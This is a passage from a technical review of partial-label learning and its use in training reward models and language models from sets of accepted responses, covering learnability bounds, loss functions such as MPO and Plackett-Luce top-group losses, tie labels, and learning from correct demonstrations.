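| Ambiguity degree g | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 397 |
| 0.9 | 1,981 |
| 0.99 | 19,807 |
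| 1 | no number |

Choosing among a million classifiers instead of a thousand only raises the 199 to 337, because the count depends on the logarithm of N. For a network with billions of parameters, N is so large that the count is useless, even with exact labels. The factor 1/(1 − g) is still useful because it compares learning from sets with learning from exact labels.

This derivation doesn't require the same labels to recur across examples. A reward model that picks the highest-scoring of four responses counts as a classifier, and g is the highest probability that annotators mark a particular wrong response along with the right one. The result therefore carries over to free text more easily than the image experiments do. It still requires that exactly one of the four responses to each prompt is right, and that one of the N reward models always ranks that response first.

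*Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem* (Liu and Dietterich, 2014) extends the result to infinite classes of classifiers. It replaces ln N with a term based on the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many different labellings a class can produce. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(θe), where θ = ln(2/(1 + g)) and g is the ambiguity degree. For a dimension of 10, four labels and the same e and d as before, the formula gives about 11,800 examples at g = 0 and 200,000 at g = 0.9. These are worst-case figures and probably far more than a learner would need.

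They also show that g < 1 is sufficient but not necessary. Their more general condition is that the ratio of set error to true error is at least some fixed positive number for every classifier in the class that makes errors. If this holds and the Natarajan dimension is finite, enough examples will lead to an accurate classifier. When g is below 1, the ratio is at least 1 − g, so the condition holds. If some classifier makes true errors but never a set error, no training data can rule it out, and a learner that minimises set error may choose it.

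The general condition can hold even at g = 1. A wrong label can accompany the right one in every candidate set and do no harm, as long as no classifier in the class would confuse the two. Liu and Dietterich call their example of this "not very realistic", but a similar case occurs in the experiments below.

A developer cannot calculate g from the candidate sets alone, because it depends on which label is right. For groups of items that share one set, such as the faces in a scene, Liu and Dietterich give a condition that a developer can confirm from the data. For every pair of labels, some groups must have the first label but not the second. They also assume that an item's appearance depends only on its own label.

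### When the right answer varies

The count of examples assumed that one classifier is always right. This assumption fails if the same input can have different right answers, as when a prompt leaves out a detail that would determine which answer is right.

Suppose that, for one kind of prompt, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. When A is right, annotators add B in 80% of cases, and when B is right, they mark B alone. The sets are then {A} in 12% of cases, {A, B} in 48% and {B} in 40%. Now suppose that B is right 88% of the time and annotators add A in about 55% of those cases, while they mark A alone whenever it is right. This produces the same sets with the same frequencies, so more data would not show whether the best answer is A, as in the first case, or B, as in the second. The ambiguity degree is nevertheless below 1 in both cases, at 0.8 and about 0.55.

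A learner that minimises set error chooses B, whose set error is 12%, compared with 40% for A. Minimising the set-level loss also gives B the higher probability, 0.77. If A is right 60% of the time, B's true error is 60%, equal to the upper limit of 0.12/(1 − 0.8).

Several distributions of right labels can fit the same candidate sets. Cour and colleagues deal with this by requiring that the label most likely to be right also appears in the most sets. They point out that otherwise no algorithm could find it without additional information. *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (2020) addresses the same difficulty by defining a condition called non-ambiguity, under which one of the distributions is the natural choice.

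An ambiguity degree below 1 guarantees success only if each prompt has one fixed right answer. This is a serious limit for reward models, since people disagree about which response is best.

### Sets drawn at random

Javanmardi and colleagues note that any guarantee needs an assumption about how right labels turn into sets. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* makes the very specific assumption that, given the right label, every set containing it is equally likely, except the set of all labels, which never occurs. If A is right among four labels, there are seven possible sets, each with probability 1/7. B appears in three of them, so g = 3/7. With more labels, g rises towards 1/2 but never reaches it, so by the earlier count, learning from these sets takes at most about twice as many examples as learning from exact labels.

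The paper describes a way to collect such data. A computer draws a random set of labels and asks the annotator whether the right one is in it. With four responses, the question would be "Is the best response among these?" The developer keeps the sets that get a "yes", which is half of them on average. The "no" answers are just as useful, because the right label must then be among the remaining labels, and those remaining sets follow the same distribution. The model holds because the computer chooses the set, whereas an annotator choosing the set would have no reason to follow the model.

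The paper proves two kinds of guarantee under this model. A risk-consistent method uses the candidate sets to compute an average loss that, for every classifier, equals in expectation the loss on the right labels. A classifier-consistent method only has to learn, given unlimited data, the same classifier it would have learned from the right labels. Risk consistency implies classifier consistency, but the reverse does not hold.

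The risk-consistent method is the PRODEN-style method from the previous section, with the same weights. If the probabilities in the running example are the true ones, A is right with probability 0.5 before anyone sees the set. A's updated probability, averaged over all the sets that could occur, must also be 0.5. So each label receives, on average, the same weight that the right labels would have given it, and the expected loss is the same.

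The classifier-consistent method treats every possible set as a separate label, which makes fourteen labels when there are four responses. If the model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.2, it gives the set {A, B} a probability of (0.5 + 0.2)/7 = 0.1. The negative logarithm of that probability is the set-level loss plus a constant. A model that predicts the sets correctly must also have the right label probabilities. For example, the set {A} occurs with probability p(A)/7, so p(A) is seven times the set's frequency. The label probabilities couldn't be recovered this way in the 60/40 example because nobody knew how often annotators added a second label.

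For both methods, the paper bounds the error from limited data, and the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Both bounds hold even when no classifier is always right, a case Liu and Dietterich had left open. However, the bounds require a much stronger assumption about the sets.

The proof also assumes ideal weights, which depend on the true label probabilities, whereas the algorithm uses the model's own estimates. The paper remarks that PRODEN has no theoretical guarantee, but its own risk-consistent algorithm has the same steps, so either both have a guarantee or neither does. Lv and colleagues claim classifier consistency for their own risk estimator and present PRODEN as the practical method. In both papers, the guarantee is for an idealised loss that the working algorithm only approximates.

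The uniform model is a stronger assumption than the weights require. The weights stay correct even if some sets are much more common than others, as long as {A, B} is equally likely whether A or B is right. *Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (Wu, Lv and Sugiyama, 2021) introduces a weaker condition, properness, which includes many earlier models as special cases, and builds a risk-consistent method on it.

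Accuracy falls when candidate sets depart from the uniform model. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, the risk-consistent method in *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* reached 89.4% with uniform sets and 79.9% with the least uniform ones. Training on the right labels gave 91.5%. The paper measures how closely sets match the uniform model by their entropy, which is higher when the sets are more varied, and suggests checking this entropy before training.

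### When the wrong labels depend on the example

Annotators tend to add wrong labels that look plausible for the particular example. A badly written 5 may get the candidates 3 and 5, while a clear one gets only 5. Researchers call such candidate sets instance-dependent. Xu, Qiao and colleagues (2021) describe *Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* as the first work to consider them.

The VALEN method estimates how well each label describes each example. A network separate from the classifier makes these estimates from the example's candidate set, features and nearest neighbours. The classifier then uses them to weight the labels in the candidate set.

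To create instance-dependent sets, they trained a network on the right labels. They then added each wrong label to the set with a probability equal to the network's probability for that label divided by its highest probability for any wrong label. For comparison, they made random sets, in which each wrong label had a 50% chance of being included. The table gives accuracies in per cent. They used neural networks for the three image collections and linear models for Synthetic Control and 20Newsgroups.

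| Dataset | PRODEN, random | PRODEN, instance-dependent | VALEN, random | VALEN, instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 88.6 | 85.7 | 88.8 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Synthetic Control | 95.8 | 71.2 | 97.2 | 82.9 |
| 20Newsgroups | 68.3 | 78.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |

The damage ranges from almost nothing to 25 points, and on 20Newsgroups both methods did better with instance-dependent sets, probably because those sets are smaller. With 20 topics, the random sets contain 10.5 on average, while the instance-dependent procedure mostly adds topics that the trained network rated as plausible. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of set size and label plausibility, and it probably understates the harm from plausible wrong labels where the instance-dependent sets are smaller.

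PRODEN had low accuracy on MNIST in the tests by Fuchs and Klein. Confusable digits alone can't explain this, since the MNIST row here shows PRODEN reaching 97.7% with similar ones. A more likely cause is that some wrong candidates appeared more often than others in Fuchs and Klein's sets.

The good results on images are also surprising because, by construction, the most plausible wrong label always enters the set, so g = 1 for every image. But this label varies between images. One 5 may always come with a 3, while another always comes with a 6. To be wrong without ever making a set error, a classifier would have to give the trained network's second guess on each image. A large network might represent that rule, so the theory offers no guarantee. In practice, training seems to find the simpler rule that all these images are 5s. Success therefore probably depends on whether the wrong candidates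 follow a pattern that is as easy to learn as the right answer.

Later methods try to model the annotator or to limit the influence of wrong candidates. *Decompositional Generation Process for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (Qiao, Xu and Geng, 2022) assumes that annotators first think of the right label, then add wrong labels related to the example because they are uncertain. Its method fits an explicit model of both steps. This can correct PRODEN's weights when annotators are more likely to give {A, B} if A is right than if B is right. But the 60/40 example shows that different models of the annotator can fit the same sets, so the answer may depend on which model is assumed.

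In *Progressive Purification for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) present POP, a method that gradually removes candidates from the sets during training. They prove that the region where the model is reliable keeps growing and that the model eventually approaches the best possible classifier, under assumptions they describe as mild. In *Reduction-based Pseudo-label Generation for Instance-dependent Partial Label Learning*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) train an auxiliary model with several branches, each of which leaves out certain labels and so cannot be misled by them. They combine the branches' outputs to supervise the main model.

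It is unclear how much this adds on real annotations. On the faces from *Lost*, VALEN reached 70.3% and PRODEN 68.6%, while Cour and colleagues' 2011 method reached 74.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size and short candidate lists.

### A wrong answer that annotators always accept

Suppose that many prompts ask for a source. Response A cites a real article, response B cites an invented one in the same confident style, and annotators mark both as acceptable every time. The set {A, B} has probability 1 whether A or B is right, so Bayes' rule leaves the running example's starting odds of 5 to 2 in favour of A unchanged, however many examples are collected.

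The trained model would not show this uncertainty, because the set-level loss widens A's early lead. If the model had started out preferring confident, made-up responses, the same marks would have strengthened that preference instead. Citing a source in a confident style is an easy pattern to learn, unlike the second guesses on MNIST, and it would recur across prompts.

Only information from outside these sets can help. Suppose one annotator in ten is an expert who marks only the right response, and the developer assigns examples at random. Annotators now mark B 90% of the time, so g falls to 0.9 and 1,981 examples suffice under the earlier assumptions. Experts mark about 198 of those, nearly the same as the 199 examples needed with exact labels. The other 1,783 do not help distinguish A from B. A developer who suspects this kind of error would do better to pay for a few hundred careful checks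 than for thousands more ordinary marks.

On the all-correct reading, the same pattern is acceptable. If annotators always mark both of two good poems, the reward model should score both highly and doesn't have to distinguish between them. But a developer who applied this reading to the real and the invented source would train the reward model to give invented sources high scores.

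## How is a reward model trained on a set of accepted responses?

If an annotator sees four responses, A, B, C and D, and marks A and B because both are good, a reward model should score A and B highly and C and D lower. Bradley-Terry training can't use these marks directly because it needs one winner and one loser. A developer can convert the marks into pairs, a statement about the set as a whole, a partial ranking, or a separate judgment of each response. These choices lead to quite different reward models, even from the same four starting scores.

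The experiments in this section are on preference optimisation and reward modelling, so they are closer to our subject than the image experiments were. In most of them, though, a program supplied the labels rather than a person.

### Pairing accepted responses with rejected ones

The most direct extension of the usual method pairs every marked response with every unmarked one and adds up the Bradley-Terry losses:

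all-pairs loss = −Σ log σ(r(i) − r(j)), summed over marked responses i and unmarked responses j

The running example has four such pairs. The model currently gives A a 5/7 chance of beating C and a 5/6 chance of beating D. B's chances against C and D are 1/2 and 2/3. For each pair, a gradient step of size 1 raises the winner's score by the probability that the model gave to the loser, and lowers the loser's score by the same amount. A's score therefore rises by 2/7 + 1/6 = 0.452 and B's by 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833, while C's falls by 0.786 and D's by 0.5.

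B's score rises faster than A's because the model had assigned B a lower probability of beating C and D. The gap between A and B shrinks from 0.92 to 0.54 in one step, even though no pair compares them. This is appropriate if all the accepted responses are correct. It would be a mistake if only one is correct, because the loss raises the scores of both A and B when one of them is wrong.

The sum treats the four comparisons as independent, although they all come from one person's marks. Somebody who ranks A above C probably also ranks A above D, so the product of the four probabilities, 0.198, understates how likely the whole pattern is. Prompts with more responses also dominate training unless the developer divides each prompt's sum by its number of pairs, since two marks among four responses give four pairs and four marks among eight give sixteen.

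### MPO and the set-level loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the language model itself on preferred pairs. Its score for a response is β · log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, extend DPO from pairs to sets. Their method, MPO, imagines drawing one response with probability proportional to exp(r) and models the chance that it comes from the accepted set:

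P(accepted set preferred) = Σ exp(r(i)) over accepted responses / Σ exp(r(k)) over all responses

MPO's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is the set-level loss of partial-label learning with the DPO score in place of r. Gupta and colleagues start from choice theory and cite no work on partial-label learning, so researchers in the two fields probably derived the formula independently.

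The gradient is therefore the one derived earlier, and A's score rises 2.5 times as fast as B's even though the annotator accepted both. If the training steps are very small, the difference 1/exp(r(B)) − 1/exp(r(A)) stays at its starting value of 0.3, so B's score can never exceed ln(1/0.3) = 1.20, however high A's score rises.

The loss can still approach zero, since it depends only on the accepted responses' total probability. Gupta and colleagues prove that training stops only when the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero. They consider this an advantage over methods that fit a target distribution, but their result doesn't constrain how the remaining probability is divided among the accepted responses.

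A weighted version, W-MPO, uses numerical grades and widens the gap further. Inside the loss, it adds to each response's score α times the distance between that response's grade and the prompt's average grade. Suppose A, B, C and D have grades of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and α is 0.5. The added terms are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and A's score now rises 6.8 times as fast as B's. The main text and the published code use the absolute distance, but one appendix uses a signed distance, which is negative for C and D. The signed distance would cut the first-step drop in D's score from 0.134 to 0.008, so the worst response would get almost no correction, contrary to the stated purpose of the weights.

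The paper also has a theorem in favour of larger sets. For an attribute such as length, with k accepted responses per prompt, the gap between the model's average and the average over all acceptable responses shrinks as 1/√k. The proof assumes that the trained model reproduces the plain average of the accepted responses in its training data, but the loss does not ensure this. If A has 100 words and B has 300, their average is 200, but a model that wrote A 98 times for every time it wrote B would average 102 words and could still have a loss near zero.

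### Putting both responses at the top

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) describes it as repeated choice without replacement. A person picks the best of the four responses with the softmax probabilities, then picks the best of the remaining three in the same way, and continues until none are left.

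In the running example, a ranking starts with A and then B with probability 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.2, because B has 2 of the 5 units that remain once A is removed. It starts with B and then A with probability 0.2 × 5/8 = 0.125. The chance that A and B are the top two in either order is therefore 0.325. The chance that the best response is A or B is much higher, at 0.7.

The set-level loss uses the 0.7 probability that the best response is in the set. The best response is outside the set only if C or D outranks both A and B, while the top-two condition fails if C or D outranks either of them. If the model raised A's score without limit and left the other three unchanged, the best response would almost certainly be in the set, and the set-level loss would approach zero. The probability that A and B are the top two would rise only to 0.4, because B would still have to beat C and D. If the reward model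 should score both A and B highly, its loss therefore needs to use the top-two condition.

The negative logarithm of that chance is a top-group loss. One step on this loss raises A by 0.260 and B by 0.554. Once the rejected responses have little probability left, the loss roughly equals the all-pairs loss minus the set-level loss, so it also draws A and B together. It assigns one probability to the whole pattern, whereas the all-pairs loss multiplies four pairwise probabilities as if they were independent.

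*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) uses a more general form of this loss to train language models on programming tasks, with automatic tests in place of annotators. One program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If neither ranks above the other, the two are left unordered. The loss, POLPO, is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all complete rankings that fit these comparisons. With a single pass-or-fail test, the programs that pass form an unordered top group, like the responses an annotator marks as acceptable.

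Adding up the rankings one by one is feasible only for small groups. A group of 20 responses has 20! internal orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (2020) points out this obstacle. Yamashita and colleagues avoid listing every ranking by working through subsets of responses. In their coding experiments, with eight responses per prompt, the loss added less than 0.1% to the training time.

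They also tested how much the finer comparisons matter. In a small program-writing task with 60 tests, the full method reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program after about 100,000 samples. A variant that only ranked fully correct programs above all others had not reached 90% after 512,000 samples, because it learned nothing until it happened to sample a correct program. In smaller search spaces, where it did sample correct programs, this variant did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for passing every test. The gain therefore seems to come more from comparing partial successes than from the ranking formula.

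A developer could get similar comparisons from human marks if several people judged the same responses. If everyone who accepted B also accepted A, and at least one more person accepted A, the developer could rank A above B. Pairs with conflicting marks would stay unranked. A single annotator's marks only support ranking the accepted responses above the rest.

It is harder to say how much can be learned from an unordered group. Saha and Gopalan study the search for a near-best item in a fixed set. If people name only the winner of each group they see, showing them larger groups instead of pairs reduces the number of rounds needed by at most a constant factor. If they rank their top m, the number falls by a factor of about m. These results do not cover annotators who mark m responses as acceptable without ranking them.

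### A separate verdict on each response

The remaining option is to classify each response separately as acceptable or not. If we treat marked responses as acceptable and unmarked ones as unacceptable, training with the logistic loss, as worked out for partial multi-label learning, changes the four scores by +0.17, +0.33, −0.67 and −0.5. Each score changes independently of the others, so raising A's score does not lower B's.

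Separate verdicts can also use sets that the comparison losses cannot. If an annotator marks all four responses, there are no pairs to form, and the set-level and top-group losses are both zero. If the annotator marks none, there are again no pairs, the top-group loss is zero because nothing has been ranked, and the set-level loss is undefined. Training on separate verdicts raises all four scores in the first case and lowers all four in the second. It is therefore the only one of the four losses that can teach the reward model that every response to a prompt is dangerous.

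Squared error would be a poor choice of loss for marks coded as 1 and 0, because it can lower the score of a response that the annotator accepted. A's score of 1.61, for example, is above its target of 1, so squared error would pull it down. The logistic loss never lowers the score of an accepted response. *Reward Learning From Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses squared error to fit ratings from 1 to 10 when training reward models for simulated robots and driving tasks.

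Verdicts need a zero point, and *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) provides one by letting the annotator pick a response or reject them all. Rejection enters the softmax as an extra option with a score fixed at 0. If the running example's scores were on this scale, the exponentials would add up to 11, including 1 for rejection, so the annotator would reject everything with probability 1/11. The annotator is more likely to choose a given response than to reject them all if that response has a positive score. The threshold for rejection can differ between prompts, which allows for annotators who expect less of an answer to a hard question.

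An annotator in this scheme still picks at most one response. No published reward model seems to have been trained on sets of responses that people marked as acceptable, although one could easily go unnoticed in such a large literature. Metz and colleagues compare six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, but none of the six is a set of acceptable responses.

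### Where the four losses lead

The table compares the losses in the running example, again as if each score could change independently. The last column shows the scores of A, B, C and D after ten steps of size 1, starting from 1.61, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.

| Loss | What the mark {A, B} must mean | First change in A and B | Scores after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-level (MPO) | The best response is A or B | +0.21, +0.09 | 2.75, 1.03, −0.23, −0.56 |
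| All-pairs | A and B each beat C and D | +0.45, +0.83 | 2.78, 2.56, −1.09, −1.26 |
| Top-group | A and B are the top two, in either order | +0.26, +0.55 | 2.56, 2.40, −0.91, −1.07 |
| Separate verdicts | A and B meet a standard that C and D fail | +0.17, +0.33 | 2.67, 2.40, −2.15, −2.26 |

A scores nearly the same under all four losses. B scores between 2.40 and 2.56 under three of them and 1.03 under the set-level loss.

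This difference carries over to the language model. The usual RLHF objective balances reward against divergence from the original model, and its ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). With β = 1, and A and B equally likely at first, the language model would write A 5.6 times as often as B under the set-level scores and 1.25 times as often under the all-pairs scores. A smaller β widens the gap. Across many prompts, a developer who used the set-level loss on all-correct marks would train the language model away from answers that annotators had approved.

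### How MPO performed

Gupta and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 had graded the responses from 0 to 10, and in MPO the accepted set for each prompt contained the responses graded above that prompt's average. A prompt with four poor responses therefore still gets an accepted set unless all the grades are equal.

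The results below are win rates, in per cent and corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions with an automatic judge.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on one pair per prompt | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| DPO on all pairs | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Set-level loss, only the top response accepted | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 |

The DPO baseline in this table used every possible pair among the four responses, including pairs within the accepted set. It learned to rank the best accepted response above the second-best, which the all-pairs loss described above never does. The table therefore doesn't show that the set-level loss beats the all-pairs loss, because the two have not yet been compared on the same accepted and rejected sets.

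The comparison between the third and fourth rows is more useful because both use the same loss. Accepting every above-average response instead of only the best one added 3.2 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Llama. This is some evidence that accepting several responses helps, at least when the alternative is to treat the second-best response as bad.

In another experiment, the researchers started from versions of the two models that already followed instructions and had each write five responses per prompt. A reward model graded these, and MPO accepted the top two and rejected the bottom two. With Llama, MPO's win rate was 49.0%, against 40.3% for DPO. With Mistral it was 28.2%, against 26.8%, a difference no larger than each figure's standard error of about 1.4 points. The DPO results come from an earlier paper, so differences in the training data may explain part of the large gain with Llama.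 MPO's win rate with Llama also rose steadily as the number of responses per prompt went from two to eight.

These results don't contradict the arithmetic above, because MPO trains a language model, not a reward model. A language model that always writes A and never B can win on AlpacaEval 2, since each question needs only one good answer. Consistent with this, W-MPO favours the highest-graded response even more strongly and has the highest win rates in the table. A reward model, however, has to score whatever response it gets, including B. To find out what the loss does to a reward model, one would have to train a reward model with it and test it on prompts with several right answers, such as the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2*.

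### Ties and graded comparisons

A developer could also train the reward model to treat A and B as equally good. Recording a tie as half a win for each adds 0.5 − 5/7 = −0.214 to A's change and +0.214 to B's. With the four all-pairs comparisons included, A rises by 0.238 and B by 1.048. This closes the gap faster, but the annotator marked both essays only as acceptable, which doesn't show whether they thought one was much better.

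If annotators do report ties, there is evidence that keeping them helps. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each comparison a label Z between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and use it to weight the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −Z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The paper assumes that labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people would prefer A, annotators might answer "A is better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, which averages to 0.8 when "same" counts as half (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). Under this assumption, graded labels have the same expected loss as win-or-lose labels but less noise, and the paper proves a tighter bound on the error from limited data.

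This result differs from the earlier finding that half-wins shrink real differences because the two assume different annotator behaviour. In the earlier tie model with θ = 2, a true lead of one point gives an average label of 0.71, while the Bradley-Terry probability is 0.73. Whether half-wins are harmless therefore depends on when annotators call a tie. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest controlling this by telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. It is doubtful that annotators can estimate such a percentage, and the paper doesn't test this.

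They relabeled an existing set of 80,000 comparisons using the scores of a large reward model. They then trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. With win-or-lose labels, the accuracies were 76.7% and 82.4%, respectively. Allowing ties raised them to 80.2% and 85.8%, and five-level labels gave 81.0% and 85.8%. On held-out comparisons from the original dataset, the type of label changed accuracy by less than one point.

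A second experiment fixed the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The researchers conclude that a certain share of ties improves learning. Results on the held-out comparisons support this, with Gemma's accuracy rising from 93.6% with no ties to 95.3% with half. Results on RewardBench were mixed. At 25% ties, Llama was unchanged and Gemma gained 1.7 points, but at 50% both did slightly worse than with no ties. When every comparison was a tie, both reward models moved towards giving every response the same score, and their accuracy fell below 50%.

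The simulated labels satisfy the paper's assumption by construction, so these gains show how much graded labels help when annotators use them exactly as intended. Ties marked by human annotators may help less.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) place thresholds along the scale of score differences and learn their positions together with the reward model, rather than fixing the meaning of each grade in advance. The annotator's grade corresponds to the interval that r(A) − r(B), plus random noise, falls into. With only "better", "same" and "worse", and thresholds at −log θ and +log θ, this is the tie formula from the first section. Each additional grade adds one more threshold.

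Other methods set such numbers by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes developers requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences or using fixed fractional labels. Afsharrad and colleagues cite published examples, such as gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades, and object that these values do not come from any model of human judgement. They report that their own method matches or beats such methods on several benchmarks, and their reward models predict the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. Their method needs a penalty on large values. Otherwise, once every training example falls in its correct interval, the model can keep reducing the loss by scaling up the scores and thresholds together.

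Thresholds could also help with accepted sets. In the simplest case, annotators judge each response separately, and a single threshold divides "reject" from "accept". A second threshold would let them separate "acceptable" from "excellent". The reward model could then learn that an excellent response is better than an acceptable one without treating the acceptable one as a failure.

### What changes when the labels are texts

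Repeated labels give the set-level loss some protection in classification that it lacks in reward modeling. In the example of the 100 photographs, A and B were the same two labels every time, so the forty candidate sets without B corrected the model's early preference for B. In reward modeling, response B is a single text written for one prompt, and it probably appears nowhere else in the data. Features such as length, tone and the habit of citing sources are what recur across prompts.

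When the set-level loss widens A's lead over B, it therefore trains the model to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes A from B. If the model initially scores long responses higher and annotators often accept a long response together with a short one, each such annotation strengthens the bias toward length. Training on other prompts corrects this only if annotators reject long responses often enough. The all-pairs loss is less prone to this problem because it trains the model on differences between accepted and rejected responses. The model can still learn to reward length if annotators accept long responses more often than short ones.

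A language model may also write nearly the same response twice, whereas class labels are distinct by definition. Suppose a fifth response is a close copy of C and also has an exponential of 2. The total rises from 10 to 12, and the modelled chance that the best response is A or B falls from 0.70 to 0.58, although the annotator's opinion has not changed. The copy also counts as new evidence in the other losses. Removing near-duplicates before annotation avoids the problem.

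Blanks matter more, because an annotator who stopped reading after B has not rejected C. If C was good but unread, the all-pairs loss still lowers its score by 0.786 in one step. The set-level loss lowers it by only 0.2, but it makes smaller changes overall, and C accounts for about two-thirds of the total decrease in scores under either loss.

The three comparison losses can't leave the blanks out, because they need rejected responses to compare with the accepted ones. Training on separate verdicts can leave them out, but the model could then satisfy the loss by scoring everything highly. A developer who knew how often annotators skip responses could instead count each blank as only partly a rejection. Suppose half of all blanks are unread, and whether an annotator reads a response doesn't depend on its quality. The model currently gives C a 0.67 chance of being acceptable, so a reasonable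 target for C is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33, and its score falls by 0.33 instead of 0.67.

*WildReward* (2026) grades responses by how users react to them in conversation, and it distinguishes silence from rejection. If a user moves on to the next question without comment, the grading instructions label the response "neutral / unclear", because the user has shown neither approval nor disapproval. The instructions also allow a second check on the response itself, which can raise the grade of a clearly good response or lower that of a misleading one. The equivalent for accepted sets would be an interface with three options for each response: accept, reject and not read. Annotators would need more clicks than if they marked only the good responses, but only responses they had read and turned down would count as rejected.

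## How much more do several correct answers teach than one?

An annotator who accepts A and B and rejects C and D gives the learner two correct answers and two wrong ones. Much of the data used to train language models contains less. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, each prompt comes with one good answer, called a demonstration. Learning theorists have recently shown that the loss from seeing one correct answer instead of all of them ranges from almost nothing to everything, depending on which rules of correctness the learner has to consider. The evidence here is from proofs, not experiments. We assume the all-correct reading throughout.

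### When maximum likelihood fails

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a learner that knows a list of N reward functions. Each function specifies which answers to each question are correct, and one function is the true one. For each training question, the learner sees one correct answer of the demonstrator's choice. The learner must then answer new questions, and any correct answer is accepted.

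The standard way to train on demonstrations is to maximise likelihood, making the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are only two reward functions, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. If the first is true, every demonstration is a 0. The second function also accepts 0, so no demonstration can rule it out.

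On the training questions, maximum likelihood gives the right answer, 0. A new question has no demonstration to fit, so a policy that answers 1 has the same likelihood as one that answers 0. If nearly all test questions are new, the error can be close to 100%, however many demonstrations the learner has. Answering 0 would avoid these errors, because both functions accept it.

This proof shows only that some maximum-likelihood policy fails. A neural network trained on thousands of 0s would almost certainly answer 0 to a new question too. But that would be due to how networks generalise, since the likelihood is the same for either answer.

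Joshi and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail in a way this objection doesn't cover. They restrict the learner to one policy per reward function, and each policy spreads its probability evenly over the answers its function accepts. Suppose a question has twenty possible answers. The true function accepts eleven of them, answer 1 and answers 11 to 20, while a second function accepts answers 1 to 10. The demonstrator always gives answer 1, which has probability 1/11 under the true function's policy and 1/10 under the other. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the wrong policy, which is right only one time in ten, although repeating answer 1 would be right every time. Further demonstrations increase the wrong policy's likelihood advantage.

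Maximum likelihood fails here because it penalises a function for accepting correct answers that the demonstrator never gives. It works well if the demonstrator chooses among correct answers using a policy from a small, known class. Joshi and colleagues argue that this assumption is stronger than theirs. For mathematics problems, it would require modelling how particular students write up their solutions instead of what makes a solution correct.

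### Learning without being told about mistakes

A simple alternative is to discard every reward function that rejects a demonstrated answer, then give the answer that most of the remaining functions accept. If all the remaining functions accept some common answer, the rule gives a correct answer. If they don't, the next demonstration eliminates at least one of them. The rule therefore makes at most N − 1 mistakes. Joshi and colleagues show that it can make about half that many, for example 499 with 1,000 functions.

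Their own algorithm gives every function a weight, which starts at 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Receive a question.
2. Give the answer with the highest total weight among the functions that accept it.
3. Receive a demonstration.
4. Set the weight of every function that rejects the demonstration to zero. Double the weight of every function that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer. Leave the other weights unchanged.

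The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. Here is one round with four functions and two possible answers, A and B.

| Function | Accepts | Weight before | Weight after demonstration B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 1 | 0 |
| Q | A | 1 | 0 |
| R | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| S | B | 1 | 2 |

A has a total weight of 3 and B has 2, so the learner answers A. The demonstration is B. If S is the true function, the learner makes a mistake, and the weight of S doubles. If R is the true function, A was also correct, and the weight of R stays the same.

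The total weight fell from 4 to 3, and it can never rise, because each round removes at least as much weight as it adds. The added weight equals the weight of the functions that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's answer. The removed weight is at least the weight of the functions that accept the learner's answer but reject the demonstration, which is at least as large as the added weight because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it.

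The true function accepts every demonstration, so its weight never becomes zero, and it doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the total weight, and the total is at most the initial N. Therefore

M ≤ log₂ N

With 1,000 functions, the learner makes at most nine mistakes over any sequence of questions, while the simpler rule can make 499 or more.

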